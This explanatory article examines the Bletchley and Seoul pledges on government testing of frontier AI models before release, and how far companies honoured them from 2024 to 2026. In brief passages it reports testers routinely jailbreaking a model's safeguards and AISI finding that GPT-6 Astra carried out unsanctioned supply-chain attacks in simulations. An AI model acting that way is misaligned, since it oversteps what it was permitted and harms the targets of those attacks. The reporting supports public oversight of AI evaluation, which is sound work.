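# The Bletchley and Seoul commitments on government testing of AI models before release, and whether companies kept them

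## What did companies promise at Bletchley and Seoul?

The Bletchley and Seoul commitments are voluntary pledges that leading AI companies made around two international summits. They cover how companies test their most capable models for severe risks and what part governments play in that testing. The British government hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and co-hosted the second with South Korea in Seoul in May 2024. After Bletchley, British ministers said publicly that governments would test new models before release. The published wording is considerably weaker, and much of the later argument about broken promises comes from people holding the companies to one version or the other.

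Both pledges concern frontier models. In the Seoul text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies define these as general-purpose models that can do a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced models. Familiar examples are the language models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Pre-deployment testing means checking such a model for dangerous capabilities or weak safeguards before the developer releases it.

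Two government bodies do most of the testing relevant to these commitments. The British one is AISI, which Prime Minister Rishi Sunak launched as the AI Safety Institute on the last day of the Bletchley summit. Its founding paper, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that AISI is not a regulator, does not certify any system as safe, and is not responsible for release decisions. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and gave it a team on criminal misuse, as Fortune (2025) reported.

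The American body has changed its name more often. The US government announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in the week of the Bletchley summit. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established it in June 2025 as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, according to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* from NIST, the federal standards agency that houses it. By November 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name used in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The new name fits an executive order that made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, which Compton (2026) reported in September in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The centre was called CAISI during most of the events of 2025 and 2026.

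In February 2024, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described several ways it tests models. Automated question sets give a quick but shallow measure of a model's knowledge. In red-teaming, experts interact with the model at length to try to draw out harmful abilities and break its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much more a malicious person could do with the model than with a web search. Agent evaluations give the model tools and measure how much of a longer task it can complete on its own. The institute aimed these tests at chemical, biological and cyber misuse, effects on society, a model's ability to copy itself or deceive people, and the strength of its safeguards. The early results may help explain why officials wanted to test models before release. On 101 microbiology questions, language models went from about 5% correct to 60% between 2021 and 2023, and users got past one model's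 safeguards immediately with basic prompting.

### The Bletchley statement

The relevant document from Bletchley is the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement dated 2 November 2023. It is separate from the Bletchley Declaration, which only countries agreed to, the day before. A chair's statement is the host's account of what a meeting concluded, and this one has no signatures. Its opening sentence lists leaders from ten countries and the European Union, but not China, and "industry leaders" from ten companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon Web Services, Google, its London-based laboratory Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI.

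The participants "recognised" that it was important for governments and developers to collaborate on tests of the next generation of models. They "acknowledged" that someone must rigorously assess the risks of new models before and after deployment, but did not settle who. Developers have a responsibility to devise and conduct safety testing. Governments recognise an "increasing role for seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", which should also happen before and after deployment.

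The statement gives governments the role of seeing that tests take place, which a government could do by asking a private laboratory to run them. The role covers only models "developed within their countries", a phrase that later debate has mostly overlooked. Governments plan to share their evaluation results, where they can do so safely, with other countries where a model will be on sale. Those countries remain responsible for protecting their own citizens. Still, read literally, the statement means Britain could expect to receive American test results on an American model, but would have no clear role in testing it.

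At the end, the participants express a "shared ambition" to work together to put the outcomes into practice. The text does not oblige companies to hand over a model to any government at any time. A passage near the end on the "mutual benefit" of collaborating on external evaluation before deployment comes closest.

### What ministers told the public

The same afternoon, Sunak (2023) announced a "landmark agreement" between like-minded governments and AI companies in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*. He said that until then only the companies that made new models had tested them, and that this had to change. Governments and companies would "work together" to test the safety of new models "before they are released". He added that AISI would build its evaluation process in time to assess the next generation of models before they came out in 2024.

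Sunak also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". He was referring to an arrangement he had announced in June 2023, under which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would give British researchers early access to new models for safety research, as the journalist Ryan Morrison reported at the time.

The speech can be read as consistent with the chair's statement, since "work together" commits nobody to very much. But an ordinary listener would have thought that the British government was going to examine each important new model before its public release. The government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*, is more cautious in its main text, which gives governments "a role" in seeing that external testing happens. Sunak's quotation in the release is stronger, describing a "historic agreement"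 to test models before and after release.

Sunak seems to have gone further than even his own officials on one point. According to City AM's *No more marking own homework on AI says Sunak*, he also spoke of monitoring models during training. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), the official record of the whole summit, lists government testing during training among more ambitious ideas for later summits to take up.

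Ministers and officials went on describing Bletchley in these terms. On 9 November, the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, told MPs in a written statement, *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (UK Parliament, 2023), that there was a joint agreement on safety tests before and after rollout. Three months later AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote in *AI Safety Institute* (2024) that at Bletchley "companies agreed that governments should test their models before they are released". Yet AISI itself evidently had no settled description of what it had been promised. Four days after Hogarth's report, its paper on evaluations returned to the language of the summit chair's statement, that the companies had "recognised the importance of collaborating on testing".

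It is also not quite clear which companies had made the promise. In his speech, Sunak referred only to "the companies here today". Infosecurity Magazine reported that eight companies had agreed, then listed nine names. Its list omits xAI and has separate entries for Google and Google DeepMind, so counting those two as one firm gives eight. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, also wrote of eight companies in a post that day. *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit*, from the law firm Pinsent Masons, lists the same nine names. But xAI does appear in the published statement, and UKTN's *Companies agree to test safety of AI models before release, says Sunak* (2023) includes it among the firms that had granted access. Hogarth's figure was nine, which could mean the nine listed names or the eight firms plus xAI.

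xAI may have joined after officials briefed the press, but this is a guess. The published statement is the more reliable source, and it lists ten names belonging to nine firms.

### Was there an unwritten promise?

In 2024, after reports that AISI had not received several new models before their release, some observers looked for the original promise. They found Sunak's speech, the press release and the chair's statement, but no text in which a named company agreed to submit its models to AISI. They pointed out that Sunak had an incentive to overstate his success. They also worried that if people attack companies for breaking commitments they never made, companies have less reason to keep the ones they did make.

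Others think some kind of verbal agreement is likely. Their main evidence is that when reporters asked about the missing access, the companies did not deny having promised it, which would have been the easy reply. People in AI policy, including some at AISI, also recalled hearing that companies had made such commitments. Those who hold this view argue that even if there was only a misunderstanding, a company that knows officials are relying on a promise ought to correct them.

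The companies' silence is weak evidence because there are other good reasons for it. A company still negotiating access with AISI would not want to argue publicly about its obligations, and few executives would choose to contradict a sitting prime minister. Their statements on the day are consistent with either account. Seven executives welcomed the institute in the UK government's press release, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. Sam Altman of OpenAI looked forward to working with the institute, Dario Amodei of Anthropic to "partnering closely", and Nick Clegg of Meta to helping develop benchmarks for evaluating models. In their statements, none of the seven offered a model before release or objected to the government's description of AISI testing new models "before and after they are released".

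The Chair's Summary is stronger evidence against the sceptics. In it the UK government recorded that countries and companies had agreed to "state-led testing" of the coming generation of models "before they are released". The government also welcomed commitments from the companies present to work with AISI to "allow for pre-deployment testing of their frontier AI models", and Donelan repeated this to Parliament a week later. The summary therefore attributes the promise to the companies, but no company signed it, and it does not list which companies made the commitment. It refers readers to the chair's statement for the agreed testing plan, which makes a fuller, unpublished written agreement less likely.

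The companies probably gave some spoken assurance about testing before release, without anyone specifying its terms. A working access agreement would have to settle which models it covers, how long testers get, whether they can test with safeguards switched off, and what happens if they find something alarming. The summit documents settle none of this, so anyone accusing a company of breaking the Bletchley statement cannot cite a specific clause. The complaint that companies let ministers advertise a promise in their name, apparently without correcting them, is much better supported.

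### The Seoul commitments

At Seoul the companies agreed to something more definite, though on a somewhat different subject. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) went online on 21 May 2024. (February 2024 is a wrong date for them. The official page does have a February in its history, but it is 7 February 2025, when the government added further organisations to the list.) Sixteen companies signed up at the start:

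| Headquarters | First signatories |
|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute |
| Canada | Cohere |
| China | Zhipu.ai |
| France | Mistral AI |

At Seoul, the companies themselves promised to develop and deploy frontier models responsibly, under eight voluntary commitments, and to publish safety frameworks on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In its framework, each company sets out which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies may change their approach later if they explain the change publicly.

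Under clause I, companies agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training. Those assessments should consider "results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate", for instance from independent evaluators, home governments, or other bodies those governments deem appropriate. The clause commits companies to consider outside results where they exist and seem relevant, but not to arrange for a government to produce any.

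Under Clauses II to IV, the core of the text, a company sets thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and explains with specific examples how it chose them. Home governments and other trusted parties should have input, again "as appropriate". The company then describes the safeguards that will keep risk below the thresholds, and the steps it will take if a model reaches them. If no safeguard is enough, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This promise is much firmer than anything in the Bletchley statement, but the company itself sets the thresholds and judges whether a model has crossed them.

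In clauses V and VI, the companies promise to keep investing in risk assessment and to maintain the internal staff and procedures needed to meet the other commitments. In clause VII, they promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except where publication would increase risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the public benefit. They should still share more detailed information with "trusted actors, including their respective home governments or appointed body, as appropriate". In clause VIII, they promise to explain "how, if at all" governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks of their models.

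Because clause VIII includes the words "if at all", a company that gave no government access to its model could comply by publishing a sentence saying so. The Seoul commitments require companies to disclose whether governments are involved in testing, but let them choose whether to involve them. The only commitment to outside testing is in the preamble, where the companies affirm current best practices including "internal and external red-teaming". A company that let no outsiders attack its models would have trouble meeting that commitment, but it could hire a private firm to do this instead of a government.

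A company's home government is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, and none of the first sixteen signatories has its headquarters in the United Kingdom. Google DeepMind is in London, but the signatory was Google, which is based in California. For OpenAI, Anthropic and the other American signatories, the home government is the United States government, and the natural testing body is CAISI. AISI can still be involved as one of the "other bodies" in clause I, if the American government thinks it appropriate, or as a "trusted actor" in clause VII, if the company does. A company can therefore give a new model to CAISI and withhold it from AISI without breaking any commitment in the Seoul text.

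The commitments are also limited to models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a strong new release that is slightly less capable than the best arguably falls outside them. The Bletchley Declaration's broader definition, which Pinsent Masons quoted, also covered some narrow systems with harmful capabilities.

Ministers described Seoul more accurately than they had described Bletchley. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* quotes Sunak as promising that the companies would provide "transparency and accountability on their plans to develop safe AI", which is a fair account of the text. The same article repeats the older claim about Bletchley, saying that four major developers agreed there to open their systems for testing before release, but no list from November 2023 has that number of companies.

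## Did companies give governments access before release in 2024 and 2025?

At first, most companies did not give governments access before release. On 19 April 2024, less than six months after the Bletchley summit, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had let AISI test a model before release, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had not. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, summarised the story in its newsletter and used Claude 3 as the example. Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, when it was the most powerful language model open to the public, without giving AISI time to test it first.

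Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson argued that Meta, as an American firm, should answer only to American rules. People at AI companies also worried that testing could leak intellectual property or delay releases.

The time that testing takes supports Clark's point about the difficulty. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, describes three levels of testing. Automated tests, the quickest, take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including the time staff need to check and write up the results. Tests with more manual work take one to two weeks, and the deepest take several weeks. A company that finishes a model shortly before its launch date would have to delay the launch or accept a shallow test.

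The fear of leaks dated back to at least 2023. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), British officials asked companies that year for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and would let someone else run a copy. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised they could run their tests through a chat interface, and privately conceded that they should never have made it. But the tests would then run on the companies' own computers, where staff could watch them and perhaps adjust a model to pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests, and AISI agreed not to type classified information into the models.

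Meta's reason is a weaker excuse, because AISI was asking for voluntary cooperation, and the American and British governments had agreed that same month to work together on testing. Still, Meta's position fits the Bletchley statement, which gives governments a role only in models developed in their own countries. None of the three companies could have broken the Seoul commitments, which did not exist yet, but they did fail to do what Sunak had told the public they would do. In a comment on the Center for AI Safety newsletter, Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety promises, suspected that they had agreed to nothing beyond the summit's session on safety testing, which produced no specific commitments. The newsletter's author revised the article, conceding that this was possible and that, if so, the companies had broken no agreement.

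AISI's own statements mostly support Politico. In February 2024 Hogarth wrote that AISI had begun pre-deployment testing on "models from leading AI companies", but the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024), from May, mentions "real engagement" from companies and only one frontier model that AISI had tested before deployment. That model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra. Three people with knowledge of the test told TIME about it, and two said it found no significant new risks.

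### Parliament asks for names

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published in May, noted that Donelan had not confirmed which models AISI would test when MPs asked her in April. The committee wanted the next government to publish a list of the models AISI had tested before release, with a summary of the findings and any changes developers had made or refused to make. It also wanted the government to name any developer that had refused access and give the developer's justification.

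The committee described the promise cautiously, writing that a refusal would contravene the "reported agreement" at Bletchley and that it was concerned "if" the reports were true. Its chair, Greg Clark, was less cautious in the press release, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, where he said the summit had produced an agreement that developers "would submit new models" to AISI.

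Computer Weekly asked the science department whether AISI had tested all the promised models, but the department did not answer, according to the article *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. After the July election, the new Labour government told the committee it was still working on access agreements with developers for testing before and after release, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

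AISI had a reason not to name companies that refused it access to a model. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, told TIME that it wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was hard to avoid "in a purely voluntary regime". If AISI publicly named a company for withholding one model, the company might withhold the next one too. But without names, the public could not tell which companies had cooperated.

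### The first published tests

Anthropic changed course within two months of the Politico story. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jack Clark later said that AISI had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 20 June 2024. It is less clear how thorough that test was. A forum post from that June, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, contrasted AISI's access with Google DeepMind's practice of letting outside testers turn safety filters down or off. With the filters on, a tester may see only refusals and learn little about what the model could do for someone who bypassed the filters.

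In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before release. This fits the role the Seoul commitments give to home governments. It also meant that Britain could end up in a secondary role, as it did in September 2026, when it did not get early access to some American models.

The two institutes then tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet together. Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their results on 19 November in a technical report of more than 45 pages. They covered biology, cyber attacks, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the findings:

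- On 40 public cybersecurity challenges the model solved 32.5%, slightly fewer than the best earlier model (35%). On British tasks at "apprentice" level it solved 36%, against 29% for the best earlier model.
- In a test of improving other AI models, where 100% stands for the best improvement humans had achieved, it averaged 57%, against 48% for the best earlier model.
- On multiple-choice biology questions it mostly scored well below human experts, but with bioinformatics software it sometimes beat them. AISI kept its own biology results private.
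- Both institutes got past the safeguards with jailbreaks, meaning prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. AISI found that it could do so "routinely".

The safeguard result is the most striking, but NIST pointed out that other companies' safeguards had similar weaknesses and that jailbreaks alone do not determine how risky a model is. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) also warned in the full report against reading their results as a judgement on whether the model was "safe or appropriate for release". They had limited time with the model and expected real users to find better ways to use it and to break its safeguards. Anthropic had the findings before it released the model, so the test informed its decision, but neither government had any say in it.

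The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, which was released on 5 December 2024. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published on 18 December, does not cover safeguards. It reports that o1 performed about as well as earlier models in most areas, but solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. o1 solved 45% of the same 40 cybersecurity challenges, counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded.

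The limits on the o1 testing were more serious. According to the full report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024), the institutes tested an early version that did not have all the protections planned for the public one and had trouble using software tools. They adapted their own software to help it recover from errors, but a better-optimised version might have scored higher. The published figures also differ for one result. In the NIST summary, o1 solves 36% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, ten points behind the best earlier model, while in the full report both solve 46%. OpenAI confirmed the testing in its system card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and safety tests, but did not include the institutes' results.

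These two tests are good evidence that companies could do roughly what Sunak had described. Governments examined the models and sent the companies their findings before release. The public got the Claude results four weeks after release and the o1 results about two weeks after.

Testing can also lead a company to change its model. The Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, reported in *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* that AISI found more than a dozen vulnerabilities in OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in August 2025. The flaws would have let users get help developing biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed all of them before launch. This is the strongest public case for early access, because if AISI had found the flaws a month after launch, anyone could have exploited them until then.

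### What AISI's count leaves out

Ilott and Leung, then AISI's director and chief technology officer, wrote in *Our First Year* that AISI had evaluated 16 models by November 2024. Ministers usually answer questions about access by giving the total number of models evaluated. In October 2025 the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament, in a written answer headed *Artificial Intelligence*, that the number was over 30. He gave the same figure in April 2026.

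AISI's total of 30 models combines tests before and after release. A model tested after launch, through the same interface as any paying customer, would count the same as one tested before launch. For the first 16, TIME could establish only that "at least three" were frontier models that AISI tested before launch. The total also doesn't show how many models AISI missed. Working that out would require a list of every frontier model that the companies released, and the government has not published one alongside its count.

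AISI has reasons for some of this secrecy, since its results can contain sensitive material. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute acknowledged that it had until then shared results mainly within government and with companies. But a list of models and test dates would give away much less than the results would. Without one, the cases with a known answer come from company statements, the joint reports and journalism:

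| Model | Release | Government access | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra (Google) | February 2024 | UK, before release | People with knowledge of the test, in TIME |
| Claude 3 (Anthropic) | March 2024 | None for the UK before release | Politico, as relayed by the Center for AI Safety |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 20 June 2024 | UK, before release | Jack Clark, in TechRepublic |
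| Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22 October 2024 | UK and US, before release | US AISI and UK AISI |
| o1 (OpenAI) | 5 December 2024 | UK and US, before release | US AISI and UK AISI; OpenAI |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | UK, only after release | Google, in TIME |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | UK, before release | CEPA |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google, the only company that had kept the promise in early 2024, published no safety report when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025. It did announce that the model beat its rivals on industry benchmarks by "meaningful margins". It published a short model card 22 days later, with only a brief section on safety tests. On 28 April, 34 days after release, Google added a 17-page document with the detailed results. Google concluded that the model had made "significant" but not yet dangerous advances in areas including hacking.

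Google wrote in that document that it had used "third-party external testers", but did not name them. It later told TIME that the testers included AISI and the private organisations Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It confirmed that AISI had received the model only after the release.

Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, had said in early April that the release was "experimental". She said Google would release a model in a limited way, gather feedback, and publish the model card when the finished product launched. She added that Google had already run safety tests. But days earlier, Google had opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, so the release does not seem to have been limited.

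On 29 August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, in an open letter that the campaign group PauseAI UK organised. They called the delay a "failure to honour" the commitments and "a troubling breach of trust". As Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, and to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable. They also asked it to name the government bodies and other outsiders who tested each model, and to give the dates of the tests.

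Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. It said its models undergo rigorous checks "as part of our development process", including by AISI, and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". This is literally true, but most readers would take it to mean that AISI had checked the model before its public release.

Whether Google broke the Seoul commitments depends on the clause. Clause I requires companies to assess risks before deployment, and Google says it did. The clause asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so Google did not breach it by giving AISI the model late. It also mentions evaluations by a company's home government, but Britain's is not Google's. Clauses II to IV would have required Google to act if the model had reached one of the company's danger thresholds, but by Google's assessment it had not. The preamble's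 promise of external red-teaming is harder to judge, because Google has not said when the three private testers had access.

The case against Google is stronger on transparency. The companies had promised to "publicly report" what their models can do and, under clause VII, to publish how they carry out their commitments. Neither promise has a deadline, so Google can argue that a report published five weeks late still counts. That defence seems weak for a model already in wide use, since reporting risks loses most of its value if users learn of them afterwards. But this objection is based more on the purpose of the commitments than on their wording.

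The parliamentarians' strongest case concerns clause VIII, in which Google promised to explain how, if at all, governments take part in assessing its models' risks. Google's April document on Gemini 2.5 Pro referred only to unnamed testers, and the company did not answer an earlier press enquiry about whether it had shared the model with governments. Google could reply that clause VIII calls for a general account of its process, without details for each model. It may have complied on that reading, but the April document did not disclose whether any government had tested the model.

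This release fell short of what ministers told the public in 2023. Sunak had promised testing before release, but AISI got this model afterwards. The "experimental" label doesn't change that, because the public could already use the model.

### Missing reports and missing companies

Other companies were also late with their safety reports, but a late report does not show that a government lacked access. OpenAI released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up its findings, in February 2025 and published its safety report 22 days later. In late August, TIME reported that xAI had still not published one for Grok 4, which it had released in July. A company could give AISI a model months before release and still publish no report, and even a thorough report would not show that a government had seen the model.

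OpenAI published no safety report for GPT-4.1. Nolan reported that the company argued GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" because OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That argument fits the Seoul definition of a frontier model. Meta published a model card for Llama 4, but safety researchers criticised it for giving too little detail.

The public record of access is much better for three companies than for the rest. In an April 2026 answer, Narayan named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as companies whose models AISI had tested, and CEPA's list of firms with access agreements also includes Microsoft. Neither list includes Meta, xAI, Mistral AI or Zhipu.ai, the Chinese signatory. Narayan was giving examples, so the omission does not prove that these companies refused access.

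At least one government test of a Meta model is documented. According to NIST, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran Llama 3.1 405B through three benchmarks between October and November 2024. Meta had released the model for anyone to download that July, so the institutes did not need its permission, and the test provides very little evidence about whether Meta was willing to share a model before release. The institutes ran it to practise testing together, and knew that two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to reveal much.

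The same problem applies to any company that publishes its weights, as Mistral and Zhipu do for many of their models. In February 2025 a British minister promised that AISI would test models "wherever they come from, open or closed" (Parallel Parliament, 2025). AISI can test an open model the day it comes out, but it needs the developer's cooperation to test it before then. British records are also a poor guide to whether Mistral and Zhipu kept their Seoul commitments, because their home governments are those of France and China.

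## Why did Britain miss early access to some American models in 2026?

Britain probably missed early access to some models because the US government had started to decide who saw new American models first. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from Britain's AISI until American officials had reviewed them. It reportedly dropped the request within weeks. But Anthropic had already withheld one model before anyone reported the request, so who was responsible for that case is less clear.

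### How Washington came to go first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a way of reviewing such models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives the deadline as 1 August. The National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, a company could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which officials would help choose.

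The order places duties on agencies, not companies. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models. According to the law and policy journal Just Security, the president had little choice, because a licensing scheme would have needed authority from a statute.

Allied governments do not appear in the order, but its timetable affects them. The 30 days come before a model goes to partners, which may be well before its public release. If AISI counts as a partner, it receives the model only after the Americans have had access. AISI's deepest tests take several weeks, so it could run out of time before the public release even if nobody denies it access.

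On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War to Itself* describes how the government cited national security and barred foreign nationals from using them. In practice, the public and allied governments lost all access until 1 July. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* notes the allies' loss of access with some irony, because American officials had been insisting that no supplier should be able to cut off the United States in this way.

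Two weeks later, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reported that two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners the government approved. One was the Office of the National Cyber Director, which also made the September request. The next day, OpenAI launched a limited preview and said the government had asked for it. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* quotes the company's blog post, in which OpenAI argued that such a process should not become the "long-term default" because it kept the best tools from people who needed them, including cyber defenders and partners abroad. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a wide launch.

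*The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report of 17 July, based on two unnamed people, that the US government now had to approve which organisations got early use of powerful models through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak. Until then, the companies had chosen the organisations themselves. The White House replied that participation was "voluntary".

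Adam Conner, of the progressive Center for American Progress, argues that the US government now runs a "de facto" licensing system for AI models. He uses the term in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), an analysis for the legal publication Lawfare, and makes the full argument in the Center's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He writes that no single step amounts to a licence, but the government now sets the standards, picks the early users and decides when the public gets a model. Companies go along with this, he argues, because they saw what happened to Anthropic in June. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had reached much the same conclusion by 26 June.

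Conner's argument fits GPT-5.6 well, since Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned an open launch and changed the plan because the government asked. The argument is weaker on motive, because the export controls may have been a response to a real security problem. Conner accepts that they may have been legitimate.

The secrecy was at least as much of a problem for Britain. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. Only the participating companies would see the details, according to the AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*. On 13 October, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

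### Mythos 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

In the first days of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, to some American organisations without first submitting it to AISI. Drawing on the Financial Times, Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed the institute. That cannot be quite right if Politico's 2024 report about Claude 3 was correct, but it may have been the first time since Anthropic began sharing models with AISI in June 2024.

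AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had missed early access to some American models, but the reason is less certain. Anthropic wrote in its announcement that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to "domestic and international partners as quickly as possible". That suggests American officials had some control over who got access, though Anthropic did not mention AISI in that passage, or any instruction to leave it out.

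The British government's public response was mild. The Cabinet Office said only that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". Others in Britain were more worried. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported fears that only the US government would end up reviewing frontier models.

OpenAI behaved differently that same week. On 3 September it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity on its own scale. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), such a model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Jones reported that AISI tested Astra in the week of its release, so it is unclear whether the tests began before launch day. On 28 September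 AISI published one of its findings, that in simulations Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software it relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

The case of Astra makes it unlikely that a blanket American ban was already in force. But the US government may have finished testing Astra and not Mythos 5.1.

### The September request and its reversal

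On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said this was "because they're American companies" and had been "our policy with every new frontier model". The official said the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models.

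No named source has confirmed the request. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) says Politico relied on the official and one other person familiar with the matter. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) notes that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic and OpenAI declined to comment, and the White House did not reply. Since officials of both governments gave the same account, the request almost certainly happened, but its date and exact scope are unclear.

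Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took the request to cover the three models of 22 September and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. Stan and Reuters wrote only of "new" models. A request made after the launch would have achieved little, because AISI could by then use the models like any other customer, though with the safeguards on. None of these reports establishes whether AISI had access to any of the three before launch.

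On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, relays the newspaper's account that Kanishka Narayan, by then Britain's AI minister, had lobbied privately for the reversal. The restored access covered unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, although the September reports had named only OpenAI and Anthropic. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump's representatives and the two companies did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

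The reversal is therefore less well supported than the request. It also only allowed American companies to share models with AISI again and did not require them to, which was roughly the situation before the summer.

### Did access resume?

At least one company was cooperating closely with AISI by the end of November. On 1 December, AISI published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which also covers GPT-5.6 Sol. The test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The network's builders had put its design through a security review and planted no way in, so the model had to find a real weakness by itself. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released in November, succeeded in all 12 runs.

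AISI ran these tests with the models' cyber safeguards disabled. Ordinary customers cannot do that, so OpenAI must have given the institute special access. AISI's summary gives no start date for that access, and if each run took about five hours, the institute could have finished all of them between the release and 1 December. The tests show that OpenAI was working with AISI after the reported reversal, but not that AISI had the model before the public did. They provide no evidence about Anthropic, the company known to have withheld a model.

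| Model | Release in 2026 | AISI's access | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Early September, to US organisations only | None before release | AISI's director, in Stan |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Tested in the week of release | Jones |
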